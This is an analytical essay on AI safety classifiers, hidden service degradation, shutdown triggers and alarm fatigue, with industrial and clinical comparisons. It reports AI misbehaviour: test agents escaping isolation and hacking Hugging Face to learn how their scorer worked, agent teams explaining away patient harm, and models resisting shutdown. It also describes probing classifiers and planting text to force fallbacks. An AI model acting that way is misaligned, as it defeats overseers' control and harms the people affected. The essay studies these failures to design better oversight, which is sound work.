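Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin. The margin allows for error, like switching off the pump at 9.7 metres when the tank overflows at 10. A classifier that slightly misjudges a dangerous request should still block it, and a user who finds a wording that gets slightly past the classifier should reach only harmless material.

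Nobody can calculate a classifier's margin the way engineers can calculate the tank's, so Anthropic has to choose it by judgement and testing. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A good fallback justifies a wide safety margin. Suppose that helping with a dangerous request does 100,000 units of harm, refusing a harmless one does 1 unit, and answering a harmless one with the weaker model does 0.1. If refusal is the only option, the classifier should trigger when the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 100,000. With the fallback, it should trigger at about 1 in a million. This calculation holds only if the weaker model cannot give the dangerous help itself.

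Biology had the widest margin. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons but was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

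Harmless and harmful requests in biology can also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology requests at launch. It considered delaying the release until the classifier was more precise, but then everyone would have waited weeks or months for the model, including users with no interest in biology.

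On August 7, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. If the new classifier is right about the requests it lets through, about 85 percent or more of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary for safety. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected many false alarms, which made the restriction easier to accept as temporary.

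### Weakening the answers without telling the user

A fourth restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card, not in the launch announcement. It covered frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original card's statement that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

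According to the card, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model processed it, add a steering vector (a fixed push to the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or attach a small set of retrained weights. The degradation is deliberate and hidden from the user. It is also hard to control precisely. The revised card reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic fixed before launch.

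Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent a proportional share of all traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30 percent of their requests. That percentage would be lower if they were heavy users, as AI developers often are.

Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and the company worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's later statement explaining why it had hidden the restriction. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and released quickly, with very few false positives.

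The argument that notices help attackers probe a safeguard has some merit. Suppose an attacker arranges a million versions of a request in order from plainly forbidden to plainly harmless. If every flagged request produces a notice, the attacker can halve the range each time and find the boundary in about 20 tries. If the safeguard instead raises the share of bad answers from 10 to 15 percent, the attacker needs about 680 answers per version to detect the difference at the usual statistical standards. The same search then takes roughly 14,000 answers, and the attacker must grade them all.

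A well-funded laboratory can afford to collect 14,000 answers to detect the weakening, but a student who asks a question once cannot detect it. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay about the policy, argued that China would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers and that only ordinary users would be fooled. Another doubted this, because an outsider who has never seen the model's full-strength answers on AI research has nothing to compare the weakened ones with. Neither had evidence, and Anthropic dropped the policy before anyone could find out who was right.

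The essay's own objections are stronger. Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, and such reports had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise. Without them, the restriction could also spread to more topics unnoticed. The essay adds that AI safety researchers could not tell whether their work counted as frontier development, and many hesitated to use Fable 5.

How reasonable that suspicion was depends on how likely the safeguard was to be active for a given user. Suppose 10 percent of normal answers are bad and 50 percent of weakened ones are. If a typical user has a 0.03 percent chance that the safeguard is active, a bad answer has about a 1 in 700 chance of being a weakened one. For a researcher with a 30 percent chance, that rises to about two in three. Most users therefore had little reason to worry, but a researcher near the boundary could not tell which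 group they were in.

The essay points out that if hiding reduced service works better against attackers, one might expect Anthropic to hide it in cybersecurity too. But this would be dangerous when the system mistakes a defender for an attacker. A defender who asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a program and gets a deliberately poor search may conclude that the program is safe. The announced fallback can also miss flaws, but the defender knows that a weaker model did the search.

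Many critics objected to the restriction itself as well as to its secrecy. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

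On June 10, one day after launch, Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that software calling the model directly gets a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. One commenter under the essay had already been switched this way while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and said the work was so good that they would not have known without the notice.

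### An order that Anthropic could meet only by stopping

On June 12, Anthropic received a US export-control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

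Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a person's nationality cannot be determined from their location. A fairly accurate nationality check would not have been enough either, because the order did not allow any foreign nationals through. If 100 million people used the model and half were foreign nationals, a check that wrongly admitted 1 percent of those foreign nationals would still let in 500,000 people. A safety classifier, by contrast, can be useful even if it misses some cases.

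Anthropic could have kept part of the service running if it had already verified some customers. Two weeks later, on June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Even a list of approved organisations would not have been enough on June 12, because American companies employ foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also need to control indirect access, for example through internal tools that pass requests to the model. Such controls take time to build, so a provider needs them in place before an order arrives.

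Anthropic's other models stayed available after the withdrawal, so a person chatting in the app could switch to Opus 4.8 with little trouble. A company whose software depended on Fable 5 might have had more work to do. The section after next covers such losses.

The safety margin contributed to the order. The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. According to Anthropic, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached anything dangerous.

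If that is right, the withdrawal prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But this assessment comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The episode also shows a drawback of wide margins. An outsider who gets a blocked answer out of the model has visibly broken a safeguard, but may not know whether the answer lies within the margin or beyond it.

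Access returned on July 1 in a somewhat more restricted mode, after a full stop of 19 days. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### When the provider does not know that its model is worse

A provider can also degrade its own service by accident. One common form is gray failure, which Huang and colleagues described in a 2017 paper on large cloud systems. The people or programs using a system experience a fault, but the system's own failure detector reports that the system is healthy. An ordinary health check may test only whether a server replies and how fast, so a server that promptly returns bad answers passes.

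Anthropic's models had such a failure in August and September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software picked poor responses more often than it should have. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the dates. One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and got worse in the last week, and another affected two models from August 26 to September 5.

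The routing fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31, according to Briefly's summary of an article from the technology site InfoQ. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its official incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had identified the root causes.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic ran its models on three kinds of hardware, so two people could send the same request and get different results.

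Averages can hide this kind of fault almost completely. Suppose one server in a hundred is faulty and gets 75 percent of questions right instead of 95. The average for the whole service falls by only 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that drop takes nearly 190,000 test questions before the fault and as many after it. Testing each server separately with 100 questions takes only 10,000 in total. An alarm set at 15 errors per server would catch the faulty one about 99 percent of the time, and any of the other 99 would set off a false alarm in about 1 percent of rounds. The operator can run this test without knowing which server is faulty, but has to suspect that servers can differ.

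Users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately giving worse answers when demand was high. Willison quotes Anthropic's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users could not check whether the denial was true, because a deliberate reduction and a bug can produce the same answers.

### The Claude Code faults of spring 2026

A second case began on March 4, 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its programming agent, Claude Code, from high to medium because some users faced extreme delays. The company's tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7, according to The Decoder.

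Two mistakes followed while that setting was in force or just after it ended. On March 26, Anthropic made a software change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. According to the account quoted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), the software instead kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10. On April 16, it added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse, and removed it on April 20.

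Anthropic explains that each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. It had started investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that this was because staff used different versions of the software from customers, the memory fault appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect the 3 percent drop in quality from the new instruction.

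That last limit is partly due to sample size. If an agent normally completes 80 percent of test tasks, reliably detecting a fall to 77 percent takes about 2,900 tasks per version. More fresh sessions would not have triggered the memory fault, however, because it occurred only after a session had sat idle for an hour.

Some of the best outside evidence came from the records of one user, Stella Laurenzo. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with nearly 235,000 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her findings, but her records covered what customers ran, which Anthropic's internal tests did not. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the public version, and that it will test prompt changes more broadly and release them gradually.

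### Cloudflare: one oversized file, two kinds of failure

On November 18, 2025, a single fault at Cloudflare caused a visible failure and a hidden one at the same time. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Part of its service uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or a program sent each request, and websites can use this estimate, called a bot score, to block bots.

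The model bases its estimate on features, which are properties of a request listed in a regularly updated file. A change to database permissions put duplicate entries in the file and doubled its size. The file then exceeded the size limit in Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the file spread to every machine in the network and made the proxy fail.

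Cloudflare was running two versions of the proxy. According to ilert, the new version crashed and returned error messages, while the old one kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked low scores turned away real people.

The old version worked better for websites that ignored bot scores, because their visitors noticed nothing. It was arguably more confusing for websites that relied on the scores, since their own rules appeared to be rejecting visitors and no error pointed to Cloudflare. The new version made the failure obvious, but a fault in one optional feature stopped the whole service, even for customers who did not use that feature.

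Neither version's response was well designed. The proxy could have rejected the oversized file and kept the last good one, which would have given slightly outdated scores for a few hours. Or it could have marked the score as missing and let each website choose beforehand whether to admit or block visitors without one. The old version was wrong to use zero for a missing score, because zero already had a meaning of its own.

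The fault was also hard to recognise because the system produced a new file every five minutes, and for a while some files were good and others bad. Parts of the network therefore recovered and failed again, and an operator who tested during a recovery would have found the system healthy.

### When a reduced mode is acceptable

A reduced mode is acceptable if the provider announces it, limits it, tests it and records it. The announcement matters because it helps users decide whether to check answers. Suppose checking an answer takes a user 1 minute and an unnoticed error wastes 15. At an error rate of 5 percent, not checking loses an average of 0.75 minutes per answer, so checking is not worthwhile. If the error rate doubles, the average loss rises to 1.5 minutes and the user should check, but only a user who knows about the change will do so.

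The notice also has to reach whoever relies on the answer. Claude Code recorded Fable 5's switch to Opus in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so the testers at Agents' Last Exam had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. By autumn, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* described a clearer arrangement for its newer models, in which each answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. This helps especially when a web page or file, rather than the user's own message, triggered the switch. Users can also choose a stop over a reduced mode by turning off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

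Restrictions should be limited in time as well as topic. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one flagged message can affect hours of unrelated work. A provider that calls a restriction temporary should also set a date for reviewing it. The almost complete block on biology lasted about two months, which is defensible for a new danger, but nothing in the launch announcement would have prevented it from lasting a year.

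Besides testing the substitute model by itself, a provider should check whether it does worse when it takes over halfway through a task than when it starts from the beginning, because the switch can cause problems too. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7, and Fable 5, which fell back to Opus in 21 percent of trials, scored 84.3. If the fallbacks caused the whole difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they lowered the score in those trials by about 18 points, over three times the general gap between Mythos 5 and Opus. However, the flagged tasks may have been ones where Opus is weak, and with 445 trials some of the difference may be chance.

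Providers need to record which model, software version and server produced each answer, so that engineers can compare them when complaints arrive and find degradation that nobody announced. Users need to know at least the model and version, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a worse answer came from a changed service or a harder question.

These conditions conflict with secrecy about safeguards, and Anthropic's concern about probing remains even though its first solution was bad. A provider could refuse without revealing which part of a request caused the refusal, or limit how many flagged requests an account may send. Both measures slow probing, and the user still knows that the model has not given its best answer. If a provider cannot disclose even that, refusing is usually better than deliberately weakening the answer, because a user who gets no answer can look for one elsewhere.

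## How shutdown triggers are bypassed, ignored and exploited

A well-designed shutdown trigger can still fail because of the people and systems around it. Workers disable it to keep working, or stop reacting to it after too many false alarms. An attacker can set it off to take a service down. Rewarding staff or AI models for finished work also creates an incentive to block the trigger.

### Why workers defeat machine guards

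Machine guards keep hands away from moving parts, and many stop the machine when somebody opens them. This hinders a fitter who has to watch the machine run to see why it jams.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a study that Germany's accident insurers published in 2006 on how often workers bypass protective devices on machines. The study combined 940 questionnaires from safety specialists with a close analysis of 202 cases from metalworking firms. The specialists estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23 percent. The occasions they named most often were troubleshooting and set-up. Some machines could not run in the mode a job required unless the worker defeated a guard. Most of the machines were recently built, according to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella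 body, so old equipment was not the explanation. In some cases the supplier had explained how to defeat the device.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents from many industries. They estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had a defeated guard, including 10 percent where the guard was permanently out of action. Most believed the practice had declined over ten years. The figures don't clearly support that belief, since the estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6 percent, and the 2006 survey counted devices instead of machines. Both surveys collected opinions, and the newer one recruited partly through social media, so the true share could be well above or below a quarter.

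The type of guard made a large difference. About 45 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as hinged covers, compared with 15 percent for devices such as light barriers, which hinder the work less. The attitude of managers mattered too:

| | Managers tolerate defeating | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated guard | 33% | 22.9% |
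| Machines with a permanently defeated guard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents who knew of a resulting accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Some of this difference may come from the respondents, because a person who looks closely at a factory is more likely to learn both that its manager is tolerant and that it has had an accident.

Lüken and colleagues found that operators rated the danger of a defeated guard much lower than inspectors did. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that defeating a guard saves half an hour per shift and causes an injury once in 100,000 shifts. An operator who works 220 shifts a year would see an injury about once every 450 years on average, so most operators would work a whole career without one and might conclude that the shortcut is safe. A company with 1,000 such operators would have about two injuries a year.

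### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing eleven people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes how the crew had set certain gas detectors to "inhibited", so that gas would show on a control panel without sounding an alarm, because false alarms woke people. They had also bypassed a system that should have cut electrical power if a ventilation fault might let gas reach a source of ignition. The chief electrician had heard that this system had "been in bypass for five years" and that the entire fleet ran that way.

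Other gas alarms did sound on the bridge, but the engines kept running because the detectors could not stop them automatically and nobody had trained the bridge crew to decide when to stop them by hand. The engines also powered the equipment that held the rig above the well, and a power loss in 2008 had put the rig's position at risk. Stopping the engines needlessly was therefore dangerous too, which is a reason to decide in advance when to stop them.

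The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that stopping the engines at the first alarm might have prevented or delayed the explosions near the engine rooms, though it could not establish what ignited the gas. The first explosion was on the drill floor, and the eleven people who died were last seen on or near that floor or in the mud pits, so automatic engine shutdowns might not have saved them even if they had worked.

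### Bypasses that expire, and tests that nobody expects

Workers sometimes need to bypass a trigger, for example to repair a sensor, so a ban would mostly lead them to hide it. Logging every bypass and having it end automatically is more realistic.

Suppose a plant has 100 safety functions, staff bypass each one four times a year, and they forget to restore one in twenty. That leaves 20 forgotten bypasses a year. If the annual test finds them, each lasts six months on average, and about ten functions are off at any time. If every bypass expires after 12 hours, the average number of functions off falls to 0.03.

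However, a bypass can expire in the middle of a repair and trip the plant, so the system should warn the repair crew beforehand and let a named person renew the bypass. Renewal can become a habit too, so a manager should look at any function whose bypass staff keep renewing. Usually the function trips too often or blocks a task that the designers forgot. The case for expiry is based more on arithmetic than on measured results. In DGUV's newer survey, 72 percent of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, including ones that detect tampering, as an effective measure, but that is also opinion.

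Regular tests find triggers that somebody has disabled without logging it. The operator of an AI monitor can send it a few known dangerous requests every day to learn within a day if somebody has switched it off. Tests should also include the people who have to respond. On Deepwater Horizon, fire drills happened at the same time on the same day every week, and the drilling staff did not have to attend. The Coast Guard thought this routine may have made the crew complacent. Unannounced drills avoid this problem, but each one interrupts work and adds another alarm when there is no danger.

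### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive-care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's pulse, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a limit. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds. More than 80 percent need no action. Nurses who hear alarms all day become less sensitive to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes the most dangerous form as a learned assumption that any given alarm is probably harmless. Staff then hardly attend to the alarm, without ever deciding to dismiss it.

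Published estimates of the share of alarms that are valid vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8 percent of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9 percent properly indicated a change in the patient or a problem with a machine. A valid alarm may also need no action, for example when a patient's oxygen level drops but recovers within seconds.

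In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61.1 percent of alarms without dealing with the cause. After they received a training manual, the share was 53.1 percent. Some of those responses were probably harmless, since few alarms need action, but a nurse who silences an alarm without looking cannot know whether it needed action.

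Training alone seems to achieve little. The pilot project *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* found that a standard training session was not enough, even combined with new default limits for heart monitors. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports better results with a reminder tool. Nurses with the tool adjusted alarm limits to the patient more often than a control group did. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and concluded that such measures may improve some outcomes, but that it is uncertain which work best and whether the improvement lasts.

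### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Better detectors would help, but only up to a point. The AI monitor in the earlier example judged 99 percent of both dangerous and harmless tasks correctly, and still raised about ten false alarms for every real one. Bayes' rule shows how this depends on the rarity of the danger. Let p be the share of checks in which there is danger, s the share of dangers that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless cases that set it off. The probability that an alarm is real is then

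p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

For a detector as good as that monitor, the result depends almost entirely on p:

| Danger is present in | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 check in 10 | 92% |
| 1 check in 100 | 50% |
| 1 check in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 check in 10,000 | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the last row, a million checks include 100 dangers. The detector catches 99 of them, but it also raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases. Anyone who assumes an alarm is false will be right about 99 times in 100, so alarm fatigue is partly a correct inference from experience.

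A sensitive detector is less useful if staff don't deal properly with its alarms. If it catches 99 percent of dangers and staff deal properly with 40 percent of its alarms, they handle about 40 percent of dangers. If another detector catches only 90 percent of dangers, but raises so few false alarms that staff deal properly with 80 percent of its alarms, they handle 72 percent. Staff probably respond better to alarms that look serious, so the real difference may be smaller.

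A two-stage trigger adds a second check that runs only when the first one reacts. If the second check is as good as the first and makes independent errors, it leaves 98 real alarms and 100 false ones from the million checks, so about half of all alarms are now real. However, the second check takes time and misses one more danger in a hundred. As with voting among a plant's sensors, shared errors reduce the benefit. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain.

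The simplest second stage is a short wait. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* examined 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less. If the monitors had waited 30 seconds before sounding, nurses would have heard about 73,500 of them. A delay is reasonable for a small dip in oxygen but not for a stopped heart, so the length of the wait has to depend on how fast the danger develops. An AI agent's supervisor can hold an irreversible action during the second check and let harmless work continue.

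### Why pilots continue an unstable approach

An aircraft approaching a runway should be at the right speed, height and angle by a set point. If it is not, the approach is unstable and airline rules normally require a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and tries again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that only about 3 percent of those end in a go-around.

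Crews that continue an unstable approach usually know that it is unstable, so alarm fatigue does not explain the practice well. Blajev and Curtis draw on a survey of 2,340 pilots, who did not see the criteria as realistic. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, and each one makes the rule seem less necessary. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) calls the practice "insidious" for this reason. Its data suggest that a continued unstable approach is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard landing, a landing too far down the runway or a tail strike. It also reports that the number of landings from unstable approaches is rising.

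Managers had done little about it. The industry has accepted 3 percent compliance for years, so it has clearly not treated the rule as binding. Only 164 of the 880 people who opened a parallel survey for managers completed it, which Blajev and Curtis take as a sign of disengagement, but this is weak evidence because people abandon surveys for many reasons.

Full compliance would also carry risks. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Of every million approaches, about 37,500 are unstable, and only about 1,100 of those now end in a go-around. Obeying the rule every time would add about 36,000 go-arounds and, at the same rate, 3,600 potentially hazardous outcomes. Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed narrower criteria, so that crews go around when landing is the greater risk. A trigger that people consider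 reasonable is also easier to enforce.

They also recommend automatic alerts, which leave a busy crew with less to judge, along with compliance targets and a follow-up without punishment after every unstable landing. The Civil Aviation Authority wants crews to know that the airline will support a go-around and never penalise it. These recommendations fit what pilots said about their decisions, but neither publication reports a trial of them. Protecting crews from penalties also means that some will go around when they could have landed safely, and the airline will have to pay for the fuel and the delay.

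### Nobody pressed the button

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that the first emergency call came about 18 minutes after the fall, when roughly 12 people had already walked past.

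The stop button was marked, and anyone was allowed to press it. On July 31, a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator, a fellow rider pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). Two cases are too few to establish what made the difference. The rider in July was directly ahead of the woman, WHDH reported, and may have seen her fall, while those in February came upon a man already lying there. Perez also cites research on public conflicts that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases, so the February case is unusual.

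One plausible explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others could act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams of AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

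Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 or less for two other models. Capability doesn't predict the gap, because Mythos Preview had the smallest one, 3 points, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

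Another model read the agents' records to find out what had happened. In Mythos Preview's sepsis runs, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had discovered it. Some agents treated the harm as another agent's problem or explained it away. Across all models, the single agents' advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, discovery and attempts at repair. These behaviours explained much less of the advantage on the news recommender.

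The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, and it worked on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. A safety lead without the document helped less consistently. Four alternatives did not reliably close the gap: a group chat, reviews of one another's work, a rule that agents report concerns to the manager, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The last resembles the escalator case, in which everyone had the authority to act but no one was assigned to do it.

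Among the countermeasures in this section, having a named owner has the strongest experimental support. However, the experiments tested only Claude models, and they measured the safety of finished work rather than whether anyone halted a dangerous system. The tasks had conflicting goals, so safer work also cost more or reached fewer readers. A single owner can also be absent or wrong, so a team needs a deputy and should let others raise the alarm.

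### Setting off a trigger to stop a service

Outsiders can attack a service by setting off the trigger that stops it. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, which hinders guessing but also lets anyone who knows the account name lock out the owner. If five wrong guesses lock an account for 30 minutes, an attacker can keep it locked all day with 240 guesses.

AI systems have a similar weakness. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the safety checks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 review everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services. Text that the user did not type can therefore trigger a fallback or a pause. If the user switches back to the stronger model, a flagged request still in the conversation may trigger another fallback. Someone who wanted to disrupt the work could try to place such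 text where the model will read it. Anthropic mentions no attack of this kind, so its account is evidence that the weakness exists, not that anyone has exploited it.

Limiting how much each trigger can stop is better than checking only what the user types. Checking only the user's text would close this opening, but harmful instructions in a file would then pass unchecked, which is worse. Suppose an agent answers a company's email, and each flagged message pauses it for an hour, until a person responds. An attacker could keep it off all day with 24 messages. If the agent sets aside only the flagged message, the same attack leaves the company with 24 messages to review. But an attack spread over several messages may look harmless in each one, so the company also needs a check across messages from the same sender.

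A limit on how often a trigger can stop the whole service protects against repeated attacks. For example, after three automatic stops in an hour, a person might have to decide on the next one. But an attacker could use up the three stops and then do damage while the service keeps running. So when the service reaches the limit, it should continue in a reduced mode, without payments or deletions, until the person has decided. Like the expiring bypass, this design is sensible but supported by reasoning rather than experiments.

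Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This makes it more expensive for attackers to probe the classifiers from their own accounts. But if an attacker plants text that triggers the classifiers in somebody else's file, the victim can be charged for the blocked request.

### Rewards for never stopping

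Staff who run a service often have a target for uptime, the share of time it is available. A target of 99.9 percent allows less than nine hours of interruption a year. One justified four-hour stop uses nearly half of that, while raising the trigger's threshold does no harm that anyone will notice that year. Most people who raise a threshold probably believe the old one was too cautious, and they may be right, which makes the practice hard to police.

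A company can leave justified stops out of the uptime figure. Staff could then label an ordinary breakdown as a safety stop, so someone outside the team has to review the labels. The company can also require a second person, whose pay does not depend on uptime, to approve any change to a shutdown threshold, but this slows down useful corrections, including ones that would reduce false alarms.

Training can give an AI model the same incentive. Just as rewarding only right answers encourages a model to guess, rewarding only finished tasks encourages it to look for a way around every obstacle, unless the grader notices and penalises any harm this causes. A model trained this way may learn to treat stopping as failure. In some tests, models have resisted attempts to shut them down.

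Rewarding every stop would make the model stop too often. If a finished task earned 1 point and stopping always earned 0.3, the model would score highest by giving up on any task with less than a 30 percent chance of success, including hard tasks that the user wanted it to try. Developers can instead build some tasks that are impossible or forbidden and reward stopping only on those. They need many realistic examples, or the model may learn to recognise that the tasks are artificial. Anthropic's replays with a penalty-free way to quit are some evidence that removing the penalty helps, at least if the model has the option early enough.

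Incentives are never perfect, so the trigger should not depend on the people or models whose work it can stop. Perez describes a July 2026 incident that shows the value of this independence. During a test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the program that scored them worked. Hugging Face's own security team and agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

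Hugging Face's defences were separate from the test, so the agents' pursuit of a good score could not weaken them. But they had no information about where the attack came from, and they could protect only Hugging Face's own systems, after the agents had already entered. An independent monitor around the agents themselves can provide earlier protection, but the operator must pay for a second system, give it enough access to detect trouble, and accept that it will sometimes stop good work because it has less information about the task than the agents do.

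## Who pays when the system is off, and who may stop and restart it

Stopping a system costs its operator money, which is one reason staff raise thresholds and bypass triggers. It also burdens other people, most of whom have no say in the decision.

### The four groups who pay

Suppose a company sells clinics an AI phone line that decides how soon each caller sees a doctor. If the line stops, the cost falls on four groups:

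- The operator (the company) loses revenue and may owe its customers a refund.
- The paying users (the clinics) have to put their own staff on the phones.
- People with no alternative, such as patients in a town with one clinic, wait longer or go without care. They have no contract with the company. The Thai patients whose photographs a retinal model rejected were in much the same position.
- Bystanders never use the line. They wait longer in a hospital's emergency department because callers who could not get through have gone there, much as drivers wait behind a stopped robotaxi.

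If a faulty line keeps running, the same groups pay for its mistakes, but in different proportions:

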